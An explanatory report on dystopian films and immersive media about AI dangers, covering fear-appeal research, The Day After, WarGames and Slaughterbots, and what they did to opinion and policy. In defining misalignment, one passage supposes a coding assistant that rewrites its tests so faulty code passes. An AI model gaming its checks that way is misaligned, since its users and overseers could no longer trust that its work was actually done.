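# Dystopian fiction and immersive media about AI dangers: what they convey and whether they change minds

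## How could a frightening story change what people think about AI?

Stories about artificial beings that turn on people are older than the computer. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which opened in Prague in 1921, introduced the word "robot" and ended with the robots killing almost all of humanity. Film-makers, novelists and game designers have returned to the theme since, mostly to entertain. More recently, campaigners and artists have used it to warn people, through short films about killer drones, such as *Slaughterbots* (2017), and exhibitions about what artificial intelligence (AI) might do to the people who build it. Games, walk-through exhibitions, role-play and virtual reality are called immersive media because they surround the audience or give it a part to play.

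People who make frightening stories about AI hope to change what audiences believe and, eventually, to influence policy. Sceptics expect audiences to leave entertained, misinformed or numb. Researchers can test both expectations, though much of the best evidence comes from decades of research on frightening messages about smoking, cancer and vaccination rather than AI.

### The dangers in the stories

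An autonomous weapon, which campaigners call a "killer robot", selects and attacks targets without a human deciding on each attack. One example is a drone that a crew launches over a road to strike anything whose shape and heat match a stored description of a tank. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, stresses how little the crew knows after launch. According to its *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law*, sensor readings and a generalised "target profile" trigger the strike, so the user does not choose the specific target or the exact time and place. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in August 2026 that the United Nations and the Red Cross had jointly renewed their call for rules and warned that armed forces already use autonomous weapons on the battlefield.

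Runaway automation means that machines keep pursuing an assigned goal, or keep expanding, after people can no longer stop or correct them. An early example is Goethe's poem about the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water, forgets the word that stops it, and floods the house. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a paperclip maximiser, an AI whose goal is to make paperclips and which turns everything it can reach into them. He meant it to illustrate existential risk, a danger that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future.

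Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users want. Suppose a company trains a programming assistant by rewarding it whenever its code passes the tests. If the assistant learns to rewrite the tests so that faulty code passes, it is misaligned, even if its user can switch it off.

These dangers can occur separately. A drone that kills exactly the people its owner wants dead is dangerous even though it obeys, and viewers of a film about such drones learn nothing from it about machines that disobey. Anyone who claims that a film "raised concern about AI" therefore has to specify which concern.

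### From a story to a policy

Between a work and a change in policy lie several steps, and each needs its own evidence.

| Link | What would show that it held |
| --- | --- |
| Exposure | Views, ticket sales, downloads |
| Understanding | Viewers can explain the danger correctly |
| Risk perception | Viewers rate the danger as more likely or more severe |
| Policy support | Viewers agree with a specific measure, such as a ban or a regulator |
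| Salience | Viewers rank the issue high among other problems |
| Action | Viewers write to representatives, donate, march or change their vote |
| Government response | Laws, treaties or budgets change |

A frightening story can succeed at one step of persuasion and fail at the next. Fifty million people may watch a film about AI and come away picturing a humanoid robot with red eyes. Others may understand the film but consider the danger remote. Health researchers have seen the same drop-off with fear appeals, messages that try to persuade by showing a threat. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a 2024 review of 54 articles, found that frightening messages generally improved both attitudes and intentions but had a larger effect on attitudes. Only one of the articles measured whether people got the vaccine, and in that study, adding a fear appeal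 to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference.

Salience, or how much people care about an issue, is the link that campaigners most easily overlook, because a poll showing 70% support for a law looks like victory. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five Western countries in June 2025 and found that respondents ranked AI as a lesser problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Broad majorities elsewhere had backed strong regulation. They argue, in terms political scientists would recognise, that officials and organised interests settle the outcome when the public agrees with a measure but cares little about it. Trippenbach and several co-authors work for campaigning organisations and want to mobilise the public, so they have a stake in this conclusion, but the distinction between agreeing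 and caring holds regardless.

The links need not come in this order, either. A film-maker who screens a work for diplomats may reach a government without going through public opinion. A government may also act for its own reasons while the film-maker takes the credit.

### Why absorbed audiences argue back less

The main psychological account of how stories persuade is narrative transportation, a state of absorption in which attention, feeling and mental imagery all focus on the story. In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, Green and Brock (2000) proposed that an absorbed reader is less inclined to dispute what the story implies and has less attention to spare for doing so. They also expected a vivid story to work somewhat like personal experience, and a likeable character to make beliefs that fit the plot more convincing.

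In their first experiment, 97 students read "Murder at the Mall", a true account of a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death in a shopping centre. Half read it laid out as a newspaper report and half as a short story from a fiction magazine. The students then rated how absorbed they had been and answered questions about the real world. Those who were more absorbed thought stabbings were more frequent and leaned towards tighter supervision of psychiatric patients. Students who read the "fiction" version were about as absorbed as those who read the "news" version, and their beliefs were about as close to the story's. This result bears on a common objection to frightening films about AI, that everybody knows they are only science fiction.

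Green and Brock tested whether people who already think the world is violent become more absorbed in violent stories. They recorded the beliefs of 50 students five to nine weeks before the reading, and found that these beliefs did not predict absorption. In a later experiment, they told some readers to look out for words too hard for a ten-year-old. Those readers became less absorbed, and their beliefs moved less towards the story.

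Later work has mostly supported the account. *Narrative Transportation* (Green and Appel, 2024) describes a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) in which stories provoked less counter-arguing and less anger than non-narrative messages, even when the audience could see that the story was meant to persuade. So a campaign film does not have to hide its purpose.

But absorbing stories can spread false beliefs as well as true ones. Green and Appel also describe an experiment in which a character says that St Petersburg is Russia's capital. Readers repeated the mistake in a later quiz, despite a warning that the text might contain errors. Audiences tend to take general claims from fiction rather than specific details. Viewers of a film about a robot uprising won't expect one on the date shown, but some may keep the idea that intelligent machines come to hate their makers,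 which is a poor description of misalignment. Stories also aren't always more persuasive than plain information. One pooled comparison found that statistics changed beliefs and attitudes more, while stories had more effect on intentions. Most of these studies measured effects during or soon after the story, so they provide little evidence about effects a month later.

A story can also change people's answers without argument, through framing, which means presenting the same subject with one description or emphasis rather than another. A film-maker can accurately show an armed drone as protection for soldiers or as a menace to crowds. Health researchers often compare gain frames (what you keep if you act) with loss frames (what you suffer if you don't), and they disagree about which works better. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* cites a meta-analysis of 93 studies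 in which gain frames worked better than loss frames for preventing disease, so the bleakest version of a message may not be the most persuasive.

Priming means bringing an idea to mind before asking about something else. If a pollster asks whether you have seen *The Terminator* and then asks about military drones, you may answer more warily, even though you have learned nothing new. A questionnaire that viewers fill in right after a film will measure this effect together with any lasting change of belief, and researchers can separate the two only by following up later.

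### How researchers measure an effect

Randomised experiments give the strongest evidence of whether a film changes people's views. Researchers randomly assign people to watch the film or something else, then compare the two groups' answers. Random assignment evens out age, politics and prior fears between the groups, so a difference too large to be luck must come from the film. The main weakness is that the viewing is artificial. Participants watch because they are paid to, usually once and alone, and answer within minutes, whereas real audiences choose what they watch and can walk out.

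A before-and-after survey asks an audience the same questions twice. Without a comparison group, researchers cannot separate the film's effect from that of everything else that happened between the surveys, including a lot of AI news if they are months apart. Even over one evening, viewers may guess what the organisers hope to hear and answer accordingly. Surveying non-viewers as well helps. If concern rises by nine points among viewers and six among non-viewers, the film's share is about three points. But viewers chose to see the film, and the two groups' opinions may already have been diverging.

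Ordinary surveys can show that viewing and opinion are correlated. They cost little and capture years of real viewing, but they don't show what causes the correlation. Watching films about dangerous AI might make people worried, worried people might seek out such films, or a third factor, such as age or an interest in technology, might explain both.

Studies use different questions and scales, so researchers often convert results into standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread around their average. The usual effect size, written *d*, is

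*d* = (average of the treated group − average of the untreated group) ÷ standard deviation.

If a film's viewers average 54 on a 100-point scale of concern, non-viewers average 50, and the standard deviation is 20, then *d*, the gap divided by the standard deviation, is 0.2. When answers follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, the average viewer scores above about 58% of non-viewers. That figure would be 50% if *d* were 0 and 69% if it were 0.5. The more absorbed readers of "Murder at the Mall" averaged 11.35 on the violence questions and the less absorbed 10.26, with a standard deviation of about 2.5, so *d* was roughly 0.43.

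A small effect on attitudes produces an even smaller effect on intentions. The vaccination review cites a correlation of 0.64 between the two. If a film moved attitudes by 0.3 standard deviations, and affected intentions only through attitudes, intentions should move by at most about 0.3 × 0.64, or 0.19. How many people a shift wins over also depends on where they start. A shift of 0.2 can raise support for a law from 50% to 58%, because many people are close to the dividing line between support and opposition. If only 10% are ready to act, the same shift raises that share to about 14%.

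### Fear, and something to do about it

Transportation explains why an audience might accept a frightening picture of the world, but not how the audience responds to the fear. Researchers usually explain that response with the extended parallel process model, which the communication scholar Kim Witte proposed in 1992 partly to account for why some fear appeals fail.

Witte (1995) argues in *Generating Effective Risk Messages* that people make two judgements about a threat. They first judge how severe it is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or remote, they stop there, as most American households did when officials warned them about radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into homes. If it seems serious, they consider efficacy, meaning whether the proposed response would work and whether they could carry it out. The more serious the threat seems, the more strongly people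 react, but their view of efficacy determines whether they act on the danger or avoid thinking about it. Someone who fears skin cancer buys sunscreen if they trust it, but avoids the subject if they think it is too late. Witte calls the first reaction danger control and the second fear control, and she expects people to switch from the first to the second when the perceived threat begins to outweigh their confidence in the remedy.

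A ten-minute film might show several hundred small drones, released from a van, searching a railway station for faces on a list and killing anyone who matches. If the film ends on the empty platform, viewers have seen a severe threat in a place they use every week and no hint of a remedy, so they fall back on whatever they already believe about stopping new weapons. If they believe nothing can be done, Witte's model predicts that they will avoid or dismiss the subject, perhaps by calling the film scaremongering.

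The other version adds two minutes about a treaty. It might present the ICRC's (2026) proposal to governments for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly. It might also mention that states agreed in 1995 to ban blinding laser weapons before any army had fielded them widely. It would tell viewers whom to write to. For this version, the model predicts that fear will lead viewers to support the treaty.

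Adding the treaty is hard. If the opening scene has persuaded viewers that anyone with a van can do this, they may well doubt that a treaty between governments would have stopped it. The treaty looks weaker as the threat looks more lawless, and a film-maker has to present both convincingly in the same ten minutes.

Two meta-analyses test parts of the model. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 127 articles and found an average effect of 0.29 on attitudes, intentions and behaviour combined. Fear appeals that didn't mention efficacy worked less well, but they did not backfire. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) looked only at intentions and behaviour, in 158 comparisons with almost 20,000 participants. Messages that said the recommended response works had an effect of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for messages that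 didn't. Reassuring people that they could carry out the response had no detectable additional effect.

*Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) applied a stricter test, including only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured what people did. In the six that qualified, threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. Six studies is a small base, but the results are easier to reconcile than they look, because fear without a remedy may change people's attitudes but not their behaviour. On this evidence, the film without the treaty would probably do less good than the version with it. There is much less evidence that it would drive viewers away.

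Almost all of this research concerns health, where people can carry out the remedy themselves. Only eleven of Bigsby and Albarracín's comparisons dealt with the environment or society, the topics closest to AI policy, and their average effect was 0.06, close to zero. Experiments with frightening and hopeful messages about AI are a better guide. Witte's model also needs some adjustment for politics. Witte classes angry protest by people living near a nuclear reactor as fear control, a way of coping with the fear rather than the danger. But people campaigning against a weapon that only governments can ban may want to provoke angry protest.

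## Did earlier films about technological disaster move the public or its leaders?

Only governments can remove the danger from nuclear weapons or killer robots, so public fear of either achieves little unless it reaches them. In November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. It drew the largest audience of any television film up to then, and because the publicity began weeks earlier, social scientists had time to survey people before and after the broadcast. The promoters of *The AI Doc*, a 2026 documentary about AI, cite *The Day After* as a model. *WarGames*, a thriller about a teenager who breaks into a military computer, has a better claim to have changed policy. President Ronald Reagan watched it earlier in 1983 and asked his most senior general whether something like that could happen.

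### *The Day After* and its audience

*The Day After* follows people in and around Lawrence, Kansas, and Kansas City, Missouri, a region with real missile silos. Russell Oakes is a doctor who teaches at the university, and the Dahlbergs are farmers preparing for a daughter's wedding. As a crisis in Germany worsens, Oakes and his wife reassure each other by remembering how the Cuban Missile Crisis ended. When nuclear war begins, the daughter's fiancé dies in a fireball on his way home. The government advises surviving farmers to scrape the radioactive soil off their fields and replant. Squatters kill the daughter's father on his land, and she falls fatally ill from radiation. In the last scene, the dying Oakes weeps in the ruins of his house while a stranger comforts him. No character expresses a political position, according to *‘Remember! It’s Only a Movie!’* (Overpeck, 2012), a history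 of the film's reception.

ABC called the film apolitical, but its director, Nicholas Meyer, told journalists that the network was spending millions "to go on the air and call Ronald Reagan a liar". Officials in Reagan's administration had been assuring Americans that they could survive a nuclear war, and one recommended digging a ditch and covering it with doors and dirt.

Groups that wanted a nuclear freeze, under which the superpowers would stop adding to their arsenals, treated the broadcast as free advertising. They obtained advance copies, organised viewing parties and wrote a manual for members who might be interviewed. Members of one group, Physicians for Social Responsibility, appeared on more than 150 television programmes. Conservatives predicted public hysteria, and several organisations set up telephone lines for distraught viewers, but few people called.

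In *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) put the audience at over 80 million. The military history writer Raffensperger puts it at "over 100 million". Overpeck estimates about 100 million, with 62% of the televisions in use that evening showing ABC.

### What the surveys found

The political scientists Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman interviewed the same people before and after the broadcast. The psychologist Fiske (1986) described their results, along with those of many other researchers, in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*. Viewers, especially the less educated, spent more time thinking about nuclear war afterwards. People also became more pessimistic about whether there would be enough food, shelter and medical care after a nuclear war, and whether anyone could rebuild the country. Their preferences on arms policy did not change.

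Feldman and Sigelman also found that people thought more about nuclear war if they had read newspaper articles about it or discussed it with others. People who already care about a subject read and talk about it more, so their existing concern may explain part of this link. A team led by Stuart Oskamp attributed the extra attention to the publicity rather than to the film. The best evidence that publicity mattered comes from a study that surveyed people who never saw the film.

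Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before *The Day After* aired and again afterwards, then compared viewers with non-viewers. They called the design quasi-experimental because people had chosen whether to watch. Many of the changes appeared in both groups. Nuclear war became more salient, and people gave themselves a lower chance of surviving one and had less desire to survive it. Schofield and Pavelchak attributed part of the effect to the controversy around the film. That is plausible, but unrelated news could also have frightened both groups, such as the arrival of the first American cruise missiles in Britain that same fortnight.

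Respondents also felt more passive about nuclear war and less confident that their own political actions could help prevent it. Witte's model of fear appeals predicts that people in this state will avoid the subject. Yet respondents, especially viewers, were more likely than before to say they intended to act against nuclear war. Some people rang a toll-free number or contacted antinuclear groups, mostly for information, but Fiske found no sign of a flood of letters or calls to politicians. ABC's switchboards took about 1,000 calls, or one for every 100,000 viewers if the audience was 100 million.

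Fiske concluded from the studies available in 1986 that the film had essentially no effect on people's sense of political efficacy or on how likely they thought nuclear war was. But Schofield and Pavelchak reported changes in both, and argued that opinion polls had given a misleading impression of failure because pollsters asked mainly about government policy.

The surveys agree that the film did not change opinion on government policy. Crossen and colleagues had interviewers telephone random national samples of Americans on the evening of the broadcast, some before the film and some after. The short interval left little time for other news to affect the answers, but the survey could capture only first reactions. Views on armaments and nuclear war did not change. Opinion moved towards Reagan, even though many people had expected the film to damage support for his policies.

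The researchers called this a "rally-round-the-flag" effect, the boost in support that presidents often get in a crisis. The White House may have contributed to it. Secretary of State George Shultz appeared on ABC immediately after the film, called it a vivid portrayal of why nuclear war was unacceptable, and said that preventing one had been American policy for decades. Some of the people surveyed by telephone later that evening had presumably just watched him.

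One reason such a frightening film didn't change policy preferences is that 77% of Americans already supported a mutual freeze. A shift of 0.2 standard deviations, enough to raise support from 50% to 58%, would have raised it from 77% to only about 83%, and a small survey could miss that. But Fiske cites more than a dozen papers, with samples ranging from single classrooms to the whole country, and none found an effect on policy preferences. High initial support for a freeze can't explain why attitudes to defence spending also didn't change.

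A better explanation is that viewers fitted the film to opinions they already held. Overpeck describes two families that a television news programme followed that week. The Bartons, who supported the freeze, thought the film would shake people out of their complacency. The Levys, who supported deterrence, called it propaganda. Both families understood it as an argument against the arms race but disagreed about whether that was a good thing. The film also offered undecided viewers no proposal to endorse. David Gergen, the White House communications director, complained that it did not address how to prevent such a catastrophe.

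In 1970 researchers found nearly the same pattern among viewers of *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945*, a documentary about the atomic bombings. The viewers became more anxious but did not change their policy preferences. The extra attention that *The Day After* brought to nuclear war faded within several weeks.

### Did it change Reagan's mind?

Admirers of *The Day After* respond that its effect on Reagan mattered more than its effect on the other hundred million viewers. They credit the film with turning him towards arms control, and sometimes with the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their land-based medium-range missiles.

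Reagan watched *The Day After* at Camp David six weeks before the public saw it. Reagan's *Diary Entry* (1983) for 10 October is the main evidence for the claim that the film moved him. He wrote that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed", and people who quote the entry tend to stop there. He went on to write that the country had to do all it could "to have a deterrent" and make sure there was never a nuclear war. Deterrence was already his policy. On 18 November he called the film "anti-nuke" propaganda and wrote that "we're going to take it over", meaning that Shultz would present it as a reason to continue existing policy.

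However, Reagan's thinking about the Soviet Union was changing that autumn. In the same entry of 18 November, he described the Soviets as "so paranoid about being attacked" that Americans ought to tell them nobody intended to attack. Several events could have brought him to this view. On 1 September, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard. In early November, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise, Able Archer 83, which Soviet commanders may have mistaken for preparations for a real attack. A British intelligence source inside the KGB reported that Soviet leaders were afraid. The Bangor Daily News (2013) attributed Reagan's new understanding of Soviet fears to this war scare. Also on 18 November, he was briefed on the complete American plan for nuclear war. He had requested the briefing two years earlier, and found it "most sobering".

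A film that Reagan saw in October may have contributed to all this, but nobody can isolate its effect. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who attended the screenings at Camp David, credits it with none. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity Policies*, he says that Reagan watched films for entertainment and had formed his views on nuclear weapons well before any of them came out. Weinberg is loyal to Reagan and has a reputation to protect, but his account fits Reagan's diary better than the legend does.

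The government's later actions also count against the claim. Reagan still insisted on stationing American Pershing II and Tomahawk missiles in Europe. The first Pershings reached West Germany within days of the broadcast, Soviet negotiators walked out of the missile talks, and more than a year passed before the two sides resumed negotiations. Reagan did adopt a more conciliatory tone in January 1984, but the treaty came almost four years later, and there is a much stronger case that the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, made it possible. *The Day After* may have deepened Reagan's existing dread of nuclear war, but there is no good evidence that it changed arms control policy.

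### *WarGames* and the insecure computer

In *WarGames*, a teenager looking for unreleased computer games has his machine dial phone numbers until a computer answers. He reaches one that runs war simulations for the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) and picks a game about nuclear war. The NORAD computer, which controls real missiles, keeps playing after he hangs up. The plot therefore contains two dangers, unauthorized access to a military computer and runaway automation.

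The film opened on 3 June 1983, and Reagan saw it the next evening at a screening that Lawrence Lasker, one of the screenwriters, had arranged through Nancy Reagan's office. Lasker had known the Reagans since childhood, when they came to his parents' dinner parties.

In *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, Kaplan (2016) used interviews and documents in the Reagan Library to reconstruct what happened next. On the following Wednesday, Reagan met his national security advisers and 16 members of Congress to discuss arms talks. He described the film's plot at length and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" Vessey came back a week later and told him, "the problem is much worse than you think". Memos and studies followed, and on 17 September 1984 Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145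 (NSDD-145), the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984).

Vessey could answer within a week because specialists had worked on the problem for years. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had warned in 1967 that anyone with the right skills could break into a network with many users. Donald Latham, a Pentagon official and friend of Ware's, prepared Vessey's answer and then became the directive's main author. As a former analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA), he knew the agency was breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications, and he reasoned that others could do the same to the United States.

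Ware had also advised the film's writers. They had worried that their plot was implausible because they assumed the military kept its computers off the public telephone network. Ware told them that some officers left a connection open so they could work from home at weekends. The Pentagon had largely ignored his warning for sixteen years before it reached the president through the film.

Some of the policy would probably have come without the film. In October 1983 Congress's auditors testified that the government needed a comprehensive policy on computer security (GAO, *Telecommunications Security and Privacy*, 1983). A House subcommittee published its own recommendations in April 1984, and the auditors later told Congress that the directive was broadly in line with them (GAO, *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies*, 1985). A version of the directive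 in the CIA's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983) has a catalogue date of 1 September 1983. If that date is right, officials had a text within three months of the screening, which suggests either that Reagan's question made them hurry or that they already had much of the material. This is consistent with Kaplan's account, but it suggests that the film affected when the White House acted, and how senior the people involved were, more than what they decided.

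The policy that followed the film also met opposition. Latham's directive put the NSA in charge of securing computers throughout the country, including those of businesses and private citizens, although the law barred the agency from spying on Americans. Jack Brooks, a Democratic congressman from Texas, objected and got Congress to override that part of the directive with the Computer Security Act of 1987. The White House replaced the directive with a revised version in July 1990.

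*WarGames* also reached Congress. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, recounts in New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018) that lawmakers watched clips of the film at hearings on computer crime. Congress expanded the provisions it passed in 1984 into the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which is still the main federal law against hacking.

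Both routes led to measures against intruders. The other danger in the film, a machine with the power to launch missiles by itself, had no comparable traceable effect on policy, even though it was the one that alarmed some of the first viewers. Weinberg remembers Nancy Reagan breaking the silence after the screening to ask whether a computer malfunction could really bring the world so close to nuclear war. A NORAD commander had told the writers that he liked their message about keeping humans in control. But the government experts who answered President Reagan's question specialized in breaking into computers, so they addressed that part of it.

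### *Mission: Impossible* and the order on AI

Forty years later, journalists told a similar story about President Joe Biden. He watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023) at Camp David. In the film, the villain is a rogue AI called "the Entity", which sinks a submarine and kills its crew. Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, and two days later Fortune (2023) reported that the film had "helped inspire" it. The entertainment site The A.V. Club went further, with a headline saying that Biden had apparently started taking AI seriously after watching the film.

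The original Associated Press report, *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023), is more modest. In an interview, Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, who had watched the film with Biden, said that if Biden hadn't been worried about AI beforehand, "he saw plenty more to worry about". The joke assumes that Biden was already worried. Reed led the work on the order, according to the profile *The Man Behind Biden’s Sweeping AI Order*, so he knew how it came about, and he did not say that the film had inspired it.

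Boak and O'Brien describe months of preparation for the order. Biden's science advisers and his cabinet each discussed AI at two meetings. The order built on voluntary safety commitments that leading companies had already made. In June, before the film reached cinemas, Biden met civil society groups in San Francisco and told them to take as long as they needed. Reed recalled that Biden had been alarmed by fake images of himself and by software that can copy a voice from three seconds of speech. These worries shaped the order, which directed the Commerce Department to write guidance on labelling AI-generated content. The order also required leading developers to share their safety test results with the government. That rule has more to do with the Entity, but officials could easily have thought of testing without the film.

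Donald Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

### Working through leaders

*WarGames* is the only one of these films with a documented link from a screening to a policy, and that link depended on one viewer, Ronald Reagan, who had the power to order an inquiry. His general could consult people who understood the danger and had waited years for somebody senior to ask about it. They also had a remedy that a president could sign. Biden had experts and a remedy too, but his staff were already working on the issue, so the film he watched had little effect.

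Reagan saw *The Day After* in the same year as *WarGames*, and he could have consulted many experts on nuclear war. But he had a settled policy on nuclear weapons and apparently none on computer security. He interpreted *The Day After* to fit his opinions, much as the Bartons and the Levys did, whereas *WarGames* left him with a question he couldn't answer. It is probably easiest to get a leader's attention on subjects where the leader hasn't yet taken a side.

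Some scientists have deliberately used films to make people take a danger seriously. David Kirby, who studies scientific advisers in Hollywood, calls this "the *WarGames* effect". In MEL Magazine's history, he says that advisers on *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, two 1998 films about objects on course to hit the Earth, wanted to stop people from laughing at the danger, and that public hearings followed. He compares such films to the Ghost of Christmas Future in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, who frightens Scrooge while he still has time to change. *The Day After* frightened viewers without showing them that there was still time to change.

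Persuading a leader without involving experts can go badly. Bankston argues that science fiction writers had more influence on Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a proposed shield against nuclear missiles, than *WarGames* had on computer security. A group led by the novelists Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle sent Reagan reports, and he borrowed language from them for the speech announcing the project. He had barely consulted his own specialists. One White House technical adviser later said they were "stunned". The government spent billions of dollars on the shield, but the project produced very little that could stop a missile.

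Mass opinion still matters on this account, but indirectly. The White House put Shultz on ABC because it expected *The Day After* to move the public, before any poll could test that expectation. Members of Congress could use clips from *WarGames* partly because the film was a hit. A large audience can make politicians pay attention even when its opinions haven't changed, though they may respond by defending what they were already doing.

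The theory rests on a few cases that people remember because something happened afterwards. The Reagans invited staff to watch a film on Friday and Saturday nights at Camp David from their first weekend there, so they probably showed hundreds over eight years. Historians can trace a presidential directive to one of those films. On that record, showing a president a film is unlikely to affect policy.

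## What did Slaughterbots say about autonomous weapons, and what followed?

The best-known campaign film about killer robots is the Future of Life Institute's *Slaughterbots* (2017), which lasts just under eight minutes. It was the idea of Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In an interview with the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (Crowder, 2017), Russell said that he and his colleagues were failing to explain the danger of autonomous weapons to the public or to people in power. He worried that because these weapons need no pilots, a few people could launch as many as they could buy, which would make them weapons of mass destruction. A very senior Pentagon official had responded to a different fear, assuring him that such weapons would not take over the world like Skynet, the runaway AI in the *Terminator* films.

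Russell wrote a one-page outline, and a production company turned it into a script that kept little of the original. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, paid for the film.

### A product launch, then the news

The film opens at what looks like a technology company's product launch. The head of StratoEnergetics, a fictional arms maker, shows off a palm-sized drone and has it blast open a mannequin's skull. He tells the audience that the drones recognise faces, evade almost any countermeasure and cannot be stopped. He says a $25 million order buys enough of them to kill half a city, "the bad half".

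Television news then reports that drones have killed US senators from one party. Other drones hunt down student activists at a university, and hundreds more civilians die around the world. Terrorists now have the weapon that the executive was selling to armies.

Russell appears as himself at the end of the film to give a closing address, which Common Dreams quotes at length. He says the film is "more than just speculation" because it shows the result of combining and shrinking existing technologies. AI could do enormous good, he says, even in defence, but letting machines choose to kill people would be devastating, and "the window to act is closing fast". FLI and its allies wanted a global ban. Russell tells viewers that they can still prevent this future, but he doesn't describe a treaty.

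Much of the film's power comes from its resemblance to product launches and breaking news, which audiences are used to watching as fact, and from the real professor who vouches for the story as soon as it ends. The makers also built a website for StratoEnergetics, which Callender (2017) complained about in *Why the Effort to Ban ‘Killer Robots’ in Warfare Is Misguided*. Even Crowder assumed the drone on stage was real and remotely controlled until Russell told him it was entirely computer-generated.

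The film's boldest technical claim, that the drones can evade any countermeasure, comes from a salesman at a product launch, so viewers can't tell how much of it the film-makers believe. When Crowder asked whether the claim was true, Russell replied, "Well, of course, he would say that—wouldn't he?" He then said that he knew of no effective defence himself.

The drones always obey their owners, so this is not a film about runaway automation.

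### Who saw it

Russell and FLI screened the film in Geneva in November 2017, during the first formal United Nations talks on limiting autonomous weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of groups that want a ban, hosted the screening. Some diplomats were unimpressed. In a BBC interview reproduced in Lifeboat Foundation's *Reith Lectures*, Russell recalled the Russian ambassador dismissing the film as science fiction.

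The online audience grew quickly, though the published figures are hard to compare. On 5 December 2017 Crowder wrote that the film had hundreds of thousands of views on YouTube, and by 22 December the total was over 2 million. *Drone Swarms*, a study in the US government's publications archive, gives more than 70 million views across several social media platforms by the end of 2018, and FLI was still using "over 70 million" in November 2021. The larger figure combines platforms, some of which count a view after a few seconds, so we can't tell from it how many people reached Russell's address at the end.

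### Scharre's objections, and what has happened since

Russell's research centre, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), reported in *Stuart Russell Works with Future of Life Institute* (2017) that the film led to wide press coverage and discussion at think tanks such as the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Paul Scharre of CNAS, who had led the Pentagon group behind the American policy on autonomy in weapons, published a rebuttal, *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. He wrote that the film "works great" as propaganda but "fails miserably" as an argument for a ban.

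Scharre agreed that the technology existed. He objected to four assumptions, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes: that governments would mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that nobody could defend against them, that governments could not keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists could launch large coordinated attacks. Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark replied in *Why You Should Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2018), published in the same magazine as Scharre's critique. Years of drone warfare, above all in Ukraine, now provide evidence for judging some of the claims on both sides.

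On mass production, Russell and his co-authors pointed out that a small American drone for attacking people was already in production, and that its owner could turn it on civilians. They expected an arms race to make such weapons smaller, cheaper and far more numerous. They were right that the numbers would grow. In December 2023 Ukraine's president said the country would make a million drones the following year, according to a Reuters report cited by Ferguson (2025). Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, argues that cheap drones have transformed warfare and that production will accelerate. The political scientist Peter Lee wrote in November 2017 that drones able to pick out and kill individuals on a mass scale would cost more than most armies could afford. His claim looks much weaker now. Ukraine's production doesn't refute Scharre, though, because Ukraine builds drones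 to fight an invading army, and he doubted only that governments would build them as weapons of mass destruction.

Russell had also expected large numbers of drones to require autonomy. He told Crowder that people might as well fly a few dozen drones, but that tens of thousands would have to fly themselves. In Ukraine, large numbers of drones came before autonomy. Activists say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflict zones, but there has been no widespread rollout, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report.

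Even the few reported cases are hard to confirm. Saker, a Ukrainian company, said that its drone had carried out autonomous attacks on a small scale. Scharre notes in *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare* that nobody has independently verified this, and Longreads says that it is generally difficult to prove that no human was involved at any stage. Scharre adds that going from existing technology to fully autonomous weapons is a "small technical step", though a large moral and legal one, and he now sounds closer to Russell than he did in 2017.

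Neither side has clearly won the argument about defences. Scharre wrote that every military technology has a countermeasure and that something as simple as chicken wire could defeat the film's drones. Russell and his co-authors answered with the Blitz, the German bombing of British cities in 1940 and 1941. Britain badly needed a defence, yet after nine months its countermeasures were no more than 1.5% effective. Armies in Ukraine bring down or jam many drones, so the executive's claim that they "cannot be stopped" is wrong as a general rule. But drones have still dominated much of the fighting, so Scharre also seems overconfident. Civilians are also harder to protect than soldiers. Russell told Crowder that defences against a swarm would have to be in place almost everywhere someone might attack.

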